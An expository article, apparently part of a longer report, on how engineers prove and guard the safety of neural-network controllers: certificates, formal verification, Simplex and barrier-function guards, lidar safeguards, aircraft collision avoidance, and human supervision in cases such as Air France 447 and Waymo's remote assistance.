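A proof for ten seconds says nothing about the eleventh. A Lyapunov function can remove the time limit. It gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that falls at every step. For the car that halves its distance from the centre, *x*² works, because after one step it becomes:

(*x* ÷ 2)² = *x*² ÷ 4

The check covers only one step, but it applies again wherever the car is after that step, so the car keeps approaching the centre for as long as it drives. A barrier certificate uses the same idea to show that a machine that starts in a safe region never leaves it. Engineers also use barrier functions to filter a controller's commands while it runs.

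Finding a suitable function for a complicated machine is difficult, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training does not guarantee that the certificate is valid, so a verifier has to check it. In the 2026 competition, one set of 12 queries concerned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, and half of the certificates were invalid.

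Another set, of 80 queries, concerned the stability of a drone. Two tools solved every query and proved stability in 68 of them, while no other tool proved any. The drone moves in only two dimensions and has six state variables, whereas a model of a drone in ordinary flight usually has twelve. The benchmark's designers also replaced the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate it, because the network was easier to verify. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and someone would still have to bound how far a real drone departs from it.

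### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers could write requirements for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A requirement about pedestrians in a camera image would need a formula for recognising them, and cars use neural networks for that task because nobody has such a formula.

Verifiers usually check local robustness instead. They take one photograph that the network labels correctly and prove that the label stays the same if each pixel changes only slightly. This covers only slight noise in familiar pictures, as does the sampling method of Levy and Perl. In one test with indoor scenes, the proofs covered camera movements of up to about a hundredth of a millimetre.

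Training a system to provide even this limited guarantee reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. One labelled 84 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the label robust for 66 per cent. When developers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

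For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, some researchers trained a network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. When this network supplies the controller's input, a verifier can work with positions and headings, for which requirements are easy to write. With this setup, nine tools solved all 60 queries about whether the controller stays close to a simpler approximation. The proofs cover only views that the network can generate, so they may not cover a puddle or a parked truck.

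Zheng and colleagues favour a modular design, in which engineers would write a contract for the perception network, such as that in daylight it locates every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of half a metre. They could then prove that the rest of the car drives safely if the contract holds. The network would also have to report "unknown" when the contract's conditions, such as daylight, are not met. The modular design makes the proof manageable, but evidence that the network meets its contract has to come largely from testing.

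Requirements can be wrong even when every quantity is measurable. One ACAS Xu rule stated that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. That mistake caused a false alarm. A rule that is too weak is more dangerous, because the verifier will pass an unsafe network that satisfies it.

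### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for systems that engineers can only partly prove safe. They divide the system into components and write a contract for each. They can support each contract with a proof, simulated tests or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee. The tool combines this evidence into a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement, and records which evidence supports each conclusion.

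The first case study is an automatic emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera system that uses machine learning and has no guarantee. The software uses the middle of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within half a metre, the middle reading must be too, however wrong the camera is, because a single bad reading can only be the highest or the lowest.

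This argument covered 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, they could state with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a minimum of 91.55 per cent, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

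In the second study, a simulated drone had to fly along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53 per cent of the situations. After eight hours, the lower limit was 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for testing alone.

The method makes better use of limited testing time, but the guarantees remain weak. A limit of 94.59 per cent allows the brake to fail in one case out of 18, and the drone's limit allows about one failure in 500. More testing would raise both limits only up to a point. For example, the researchers assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99 per cent of the time, so the method could never certify more than 99 per cent for the whole system. The "camera" reading was the true distance with random noise added, so the tests included no real vision network. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

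### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious version of this approach. An AI system would have a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the tools and try them in areas such as energy networks.

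Critics object that no world model can be accurate enough. A street contains people, animals, ice and roadworks, and a proof is worthless in a situation the model wrongly rules out. The evidence so far gives this objection some support. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies and found that few methods had much real-world validation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists useful and correct models of the environment among the unsolved problems for reinforcement learning.

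A defender can reply that a model need not be accurate in detail as long as it includes everything that could happen. An engineer who does not know exactly how well the brakes work can assume that they slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second, and the proof then holds for any brakes that meet that minimum. Closed-loop verifiers already do this when they allow for every disturbance within a given range.

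This is a good reply for brakes, but it runs into difficulty with people. Suppose the model allows a child to step out from behind any parked van, two metres in front of the car. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the highest speed *v* from which it can stop in time satisfies:

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 6) = 2

The solution is about 2.7 metres per second, or 10 kilometres per hour, and a car with this guarantee would have to drive this slowly past every parked van. If the engineer assumes instead that children rarely step out, the car can go faster, but the proof then depends on an estimate of how rarely they do. Nobody can derive that estimate from mathematics, and it may be wrong in a new city.

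The objection is therefore much stronger for open worlds than for closed ones. In a warehouse without people, or in airspace where every aircraft reports its position, a cautious model can include nearly everything that matters and still leave the machine useful. On a street, engineers have to choose between a proof that requires the car to drive very slowly and one that relies on statistics about human behaviour. A proof that relies on statistics can still be valuable because it rules out mistakes in the controller and makes the remaining assumptions explicit.

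### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to take experts a long time, but AI is quickly removing that obstacle. For ScenicProver's emergency brake, people wrote the proofs by hand in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For the drone, which was about equally complex, the AI programming tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust the AI, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. ScenicProver also generates the statements to be proved directly from the engineers' contracts, so the AI cannot substitute easier ones.

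AI can also write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to produce Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 main queries with no penalties for wrong answers. Such tools should make it easier to verify larger networks and to repeat proofs after each update, although the hardest cases may remain impractical because the problem is NP-complete.

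The requirement and the world model are harder to automate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that AI models could draft specifications from engineering documents and point out missing assumptions. Software can check these drafts for contradictions and for conflicts with recorded behaviour. But a proof checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement. People still have to decide what the machine must never do, and somebody has to measure how the brakes, the sensors and the people on the street behave.

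For a car that depends on a learned camera system, faster proofs therefore help most with the parts around the network. Engineers can prove that a simple component limits the damage when the network is wrong. The middle-reading rule does this as long as the radar and laser are working within their guarantees.

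## Can a simpler safeguard contain it during operation?

Runtime assurance protects a machine from faults in a complex controller, such as a neural network. A simpler, trusted component monitors the controller and overrides it when the machine nears its safety limits. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network, provided that the override comes early enough.

### The Simplex design

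The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines, and developers have since applied it to learned ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

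- The primary controller performs the task well, but nobody has fully verified it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop.
- The monitor checks how close the machine is to a safety limit.
- The switching rule decides which controller's command reaches the motors.

Control must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, which is a stricter test than checking whether the machine is within its limits now.

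One way to do this is to repeat a short routine many times a second:

1. The software calculates where the primary controller's next action would take the machine.
2. It simulates the backup taking over from there.
3. If the backup would stay within the limits and reach a state it can maintain, such as standing still, the software allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over at once.

The software allows an action only after checking that the backup can keep the machine safe afterwards. If the next action fails this check, the backup can therefore still take over safely. This holds whatever the primary controller does, as long as the machine starts in a recoverable state and the simulation is accurate enough.

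Engineers can also work out the recoverable states in advance. That makes the check faster, but the calculation becomes impractical for complicated machines and usually excludes many safe states. Simulation during operation handles complexity better, but its errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable states as the main constraint on a safe switching rule.

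Simplex is especially attractive for learned controllers because the proof covers only the guard, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, since runtime assurance is meant to supplement that confidence, not replace it.

### A barrier function for braking

A simple switch lets the network do as it likes until the last moment and then applies the backup in full. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a formula *h*(*x*) that gives every state *x* of the machine a number, and the safe set contains the states where *h*(*x*) is at least 0. The machine stays in that set if every action satisfies:

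rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*(*x*)

Here α is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. The formula is valid only if, in every safe state, the machine can physically carry out at least one action that meets the condition.

The guard then changes the network's command *u*₀ as little as possible. It picks the command *u* that minimises

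(*u* − *u*₀)²

among those that meet the condition. A command that already meets it passes through unchanged.

Suppose a car travels at speed *v* towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by *b* metres per second every second. It needs *v*² ÷ (2*b*) metres to stop, so a suitable function is:

*h* = gap − *v*² ÷ (2*b*)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with *b* = 6, the stopping distance is 400 ÷ 12 = 33.3 metres. If the car accelerates at *a* (negative when it brakes), the gap shrinks by *v* metres per second and the stopping distance grows by *v* × *a* ÷ *b*. The rate of change of *h* is therefore −*v* − *v* × *a* ÷ *b*, and the condition becomes:

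*a* ≤ *b* × (α × *h* ÷ *v* − 1)

The table shows what happens at 20 m/s with α = 1 per second if the network has not detected the lorry and outputs a command to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Gap | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

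An ideal Simplex switch would let the car accelerate at the first three distances and apply full braking at the last, whereas the filter starts braking gently much earlier.

Real brakes take time to respond, and sensors make errors. Suppose the car travels at a steady speed for half a second before the brakes act, and its sensor may overstate the gap by up to 2 metres. The function then needs two more terms:

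*h* = measured gap − 2 − 0.5*v* − *v*² ÷ (2*b*)

At 20 m/s, the car must now start full braking when the sensor reads 2 + 10 + 33.3 = 45.3 metres. A guard that ignored the delay and the error would wait until the reading was 33.3. The lorry could then be only 31.3 metres away, and the car would cover 10 of those before the brakes acted. It would hit the lorry at

√(400 − 2 × 6 × 21.3) ≈ 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

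An error in *b* can do even more damage. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car with the corrected guard still hits the lorry at about 51 km/h. To be safe, engineers can assume weak brakes, but the car then has to leave very long gaps on dry roads too.

### Shields and rules for traffic

In reinforcement learning, engineers often call the guard a shield. It checks each action the policy selects against a formal safety rule and replaces any action that breaks the rule. A shield can also work during training, so the policy makes fewer dangerous errors as it learns by trial and error. But the policy may then never learn to avoid dangers that the shield always removes, so taking the shield away later is risky.

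Newcomb and Ochoa describe a system that replaces each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. It locates important objects with a small detector trained on a handful of labelled images, so its guarantee also depends on that detector. In another system, several machines share a space. Giving each machine its own shield may block every useful move, so neighbouring machines temporarily share one that coordinates them.

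A guard for ordinary traffic faces the same problem as the proof about parked vans: if it allows for everything people might do, the car can hardly move. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, allows only for behaviour that it defines as reasonable. It turns duties such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is:

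*vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *w*² ÷ (2*B*)

The follower drives at speed *v* and the car ahead at *w*. The follower takes *ρ* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. With both cars at 20 m/s, *ρ* = 0.5, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8, the gap is:

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

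The follower would need 47 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. It can drive closer to a moving car because that car itself needs at least 25 metres to stop. This reasoning fails if the car ahead runs into a lorry and stops almost instantly. The follower may then crash while obeying the formula, and although it would not be responsible under the framework, its passengers would still be unprotected. Somebody also has to choose which numbers count as reasonable.

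### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

Shields, barrier functions and traffic formulas all rely on accurate information about the surroundings. A different kind of monitor looks for signs that the network is operating in conditions it was not trained for. Newcomb and Ochoa describe one that records how strongly selected neurons respond to each training example and raises an alarm if a new input produces a pattern outside the recorded set. An alarm guarantees that no training example was close to the new input by the monitor's measure of closeness. However, the network can still give a wrong answer without triggering an alarm, and in real use the method can produce many false alarms.

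Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but at 20 m/s the car travels 10 metres during each half-second of waiting.

Other monitors check whether the machine has left its operating domain. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a simplified simulation of an autonomous ship. The program sorts conditions into situations, such as "few vessels nearby, short time to collision", and estimates how likely each is to lead to another or to a failure. When another vessel behaves unexpectedly, the program recalculates the risks and prevents the ship from continuing into the most dangerous situations, for example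 by a crash stop.

With a fixed controller, the ship broke a safety requirement in all 20 test cases, and the new program prevented this in 14. However, the requirements were so loose that one allowed almost a 95 per cent chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations. This is evidence that the program can reduce calculated risk, but a ship that met that requirement could still be very dangerous.

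### Ground collisions and the X-62A

The strongest flight evidence for runtime assurance comes from a system that guards human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

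Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions only third. The system therefore stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

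The designers also measured how late the system could wait before pulling up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. That figure is far short of the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, but if it holds for dives that would otherwise end in a crash, the system prevents 49 out of 50 of those crashes.

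This safeguard has a much easier task than one for a car, because mountains stay where the map shows them. The rescue is also evidence about a safeguard for human pilots, although the same manoeuvre could protect an aircraft flown by a learned controller.

Machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. According to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), the aircraft flew a mock dogfight against a piloted F-16 in 2023. Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024) reports that in May 2024 it carried the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed jet.

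In 2026, AI agents flying the X-62 VISTA used an infrared sensor to perform 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). According to Bennet (2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*), the aircraft follows AI commands within limits that its users set. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

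These flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter through demanding manoeuvres, but they are much weaker evidence that software limits can contain it. According to InternetUA, pilots remain on board the X-62A and are responsible for safety, so the limits did not have to ensure it alone. Even if all 27 intercepts were flawless, they could rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent (3 ÷ 27).

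### Storing a network's mistakes

For some tasks, engineers can find all of a network's mistakes in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of aircraft collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Their networks, like the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified, replace a table of correct advice that is too large for current aircraft computers. They ran the networks on every situation in the table and stored each one that a network got wrong, with the correct advice. During flight, the software uses the stored advice if it has any for the situation, and otherwise uses the network.

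| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for network and stored mistakes | 5 MB | 234 MB |

A table-only system would need at least 4.3 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes. The combined system matches the table exactly in every listed situation, however bad the network is. With a worse network, the system only has to store more mistakes.

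The guarantee does not cover situations that fall between those in the table. For these, the software uses the nearest listed situation. The horizontal table has only 41 directions for the other aircraft, about one every 9 degrees. An earlier version of the method covered continuous ranges, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds. The new horizontal system also fixes both aircraft's speeds, at about 220 km/h, whereas the official standards go up to 600 knots (1,100 km/h). Christensen and colleagues expect a full-scale version to be considerably larger.

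More importantly, the method needs a complete table of correct answers. One exists for this task because engineers had already computed the advice, which the network only compresses. No such table exists for every possible camera image. The method therefore gives strong assurance where written rules already work, but little help in open environments, where developers most want to use learning.

### Guards that share the network's perception

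The braking guard needs the gap to the lorry. If that figure comes from the same network that missed the lorry, the guard will not brake. Zheng and colleagues likewise point out that when a car's description of the scene omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct about the description and still be wrong about the street.

Shared perception can cancel most of the benefit of a guard. The earlier estimate of one failure in a billion hours, for a controller that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, assumed an independent safeguard. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of the controller's dangerous failures also blinds the guard. The combined rate is then at least

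10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million hours,

which is a hundred times worse. Making the rest of the guard more reliable would hardly help.

Engineers can give the guard its own sensor and a detection method that uses no learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) does this with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The guard groups the lidar points by simple geometry. Mathematical analysis shows that it detects every obstacle tall enough for its distance, and this sets a maximum speed from which the car can always stop in time.

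The researchers made the learned driving system miss an obstacle on purpose and ran each simulated test ten times. They also tried a version of the guard that received lane positions from the learned system.

| Outcome | No guard | Lidar guard | Lidar guard with lane positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full stops, obstacle in the next lane | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

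The guard missed no dangerous obstacle in ten runs, but so few runs can rule out only a miss rate above about 26 per cent. The tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. The guard also detects only that something is there, so it cannot stop a car from running a red light.

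An independent sensor is still a good answer to the objection, because a solid object in the road is dangerous however the network classifies it. Radar, lidar and cameras also tend to fail in different conditions, so a condition that disables one is less likely to disable all of them. Such a safeguard helps only if it is switched on, and Volvo's emergency brake was off in the Tempe crash.

### The cost of caution

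The lidar guard stopped the car in nine of ten runs for an obstacle in the next lane, because it could not tell which lane the obstacle was in. On a real road, needless emergency stops would delay passengers and could cause rear-end collisions. People may also respond by weakening the guard, as Uber's engineers did with their one-second braking delay, or by turning it off, as the F-16 pilot expected, which can lead to missed dangers.

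More information can make a guard less cautious. When given lane positions, Bansal and colleagues' guard stopped the car in only three runs, and in most of the others it just released the accelerator. Safety standards normally forbid a guard from using unverified learned information. But the researchers prove that a guard for obstacle detection can use another learned output without weakening its original guarantee, provided that neither output depends on the other. A shared earlier stage, such as one that prepares the sensor data for obstacle detection, would not qualify because its faults could cause errors in both the network and the guard.

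That proof is sound given its assumptions, but they are generous. In the simulated car, one end-to-end network produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data, so an unfamiliar scene could corrupt both outputs even if neither uses the other. The researchers accept that the new guard is somewhat less protective than the old one when both outputs are wrong, and their guarantee excludes such cases.

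The guard can also warn the planner before intervening. In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues passed the position of the missed obstacle to a planner that could still change its route. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. The guard still checks the new route and brakes if it is unsafe.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safeguard can only be as safe as the fallback it triggers. A warehouse robot can nearly always stop safely, but a car on a fast motorway often cannot, and an airliner in flight cannot stop at all. Even a usually sensible manoeuvre can be wrong for the situation, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

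Designers therefore adapt the fallback to the machine. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane could fly in a safe circle and a spacecraft enter a safe orbit. Some aircraft guards choose between several manoeuvres, but these can conflict. For example, an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may leave its permitted airspace. A combined guard can look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more to build than separate guards.

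The guard's own equipment can fail too. If its navigation data were wrong, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when it detects a fault in a system it depends on. The aircraft then loses the guard's protection. Duplicate sensors and computers make this happen less often. A car likewise needs spare steering, brakes and power to reach a safe place after a failure instead of stopping where it is.

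The fallback for a busy street may have to change lanes, give way and find somewhere to park, which requires much of the perception and planning that made the main controller hard to verify. Hobbs and colleagues describe a partial solution in which an unverified program, which can be a neural network, proposes escape routes and a simple program checks each one. If the unverified program finds no new safe route, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. This works well while the surroundings stay as predicted, but in traffic an escape route can become unsafe within a second. Where no simple manoeuvre is reliably safe, many designs hand control to a person.

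## Can a human supervisor make up for its weaknesses?

According to the ICRC, a supervisor can take over safely only if they always know what is going on, have enough time to act, and have a working means of intervening, such as physical controls or a permanent communication link. Better automation undermines the supervisor's awareness by leaving them less to do, and faster automation reduces the time they have to act. A working means of intervening is harder to provide when a few people supervise a large fleet from far away.

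### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants and aircraft whose designers had automated most of the work. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they cannot automate. The operator must also monitor the automation, but even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, no person can check all its decisions in time.

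A supervisor whose eyes are on the road can still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then approached an obstacle that it would not avoid. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers watched the obstacle and crashed into it because they expected the car to deal with it.

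Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that, in a simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The ICRC adds that an operator may treat the machine as an authority and shift moral responsibility onto it.

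People given advice that is hard to understand may start to ignore all of it or accept it without understanding it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) illustrate this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* with an invented case in which software suggests landing sequences to an air traffic controller who may not have time to make sense of them.

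Supervisors also lose skills they do not practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even those who rarely did so. They had more trouble with the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments, and a supervisor needs these skills most when the automation disengages.

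### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft was in steady cruise, and the readings recovered within about a minute. But one pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

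The pilots had working controls and several minutes to act, but they never recognised the stall. A warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped because the software treated very low speed readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could set the warning off again. French investigators also found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

The autopilot did not use machine learning. When the sensors failed, it worked as designed, detecting the conflicting readings and alerting the crew. A learned controller could make the handover harder, because a network that misreads a scene with high confidence may give no alert.

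### How long drivers need

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver first steers or brakes deliberately. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, which may explain much of the difference.

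Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Complex surroundings slow people down too. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, younger drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. A learned controller is also more likely to need help in dense traffic.

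A car can keep getting closer to a collision after its driver takes over and brakes. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with driver assistance that requires constant supervision. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

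This shows that the danger often peaks after the handover, so a car that switches off its collision protection at that moment does so too early. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. People often take over because a situation is already deteriorating, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done next.

### The Patriot incidents

Weapons can leave a human supervisor even less time to react. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The software followed written rules and did not use machine learning.

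The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they believed the missile was coming for them. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no link to the wider network that could have corrected the mistake. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crew could have held fire, but almost all their information came from the system they were supposed to check.

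Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. The ICRC cites friendly-fire accidents like this one as cases where an operator could not deactivate an air defence system in time.

### Advice from a distance

Operators of driverless vehicles employ remote assistants. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their arrangements in letters to US senator Edward Markey. Aurora's assistants can only advise its driverless trucks, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck follows the advice only if its software finds a safe way to do so, and pulls over safely if nobody answers. Waymo's cars likewise request advice and may reject it, and they usually resolve the problem before anyone replies. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph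 or less and then drive at up to 10 mph.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, although many cars may be parked or charging. Each assistant answers a request and then returns to a shared pool, rather than watching a fixed group of cars. The number of requests would show how heavily the cars depend on people, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies asked for this number refused to disclose it.

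The average one-way delay between car and assistant ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among companies that reported it. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 mph (56 km/h) travels about 8 metres during the 500-millisecond round trip to an assistant abroad, before counting the seconds a person needs to read the scene and answer. Remote assistance therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not use it for that. Delay matters much more for remote driving, which research cited by Markey's office suggests can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds. Tesla's speed limit reduces this risk, since a car at 10 mph travels only 1.3 metres in that time.

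Assistants can also introduce errors. In January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent an assistant a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary finding that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus, but the car should have stayed stopped. The software made the final decision, but it had sent the query because its own classification was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

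### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its operations. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood waiting for answers.

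Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and about 55 minutes later Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when they could not proceed without help, though not all of these were at dark lights. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

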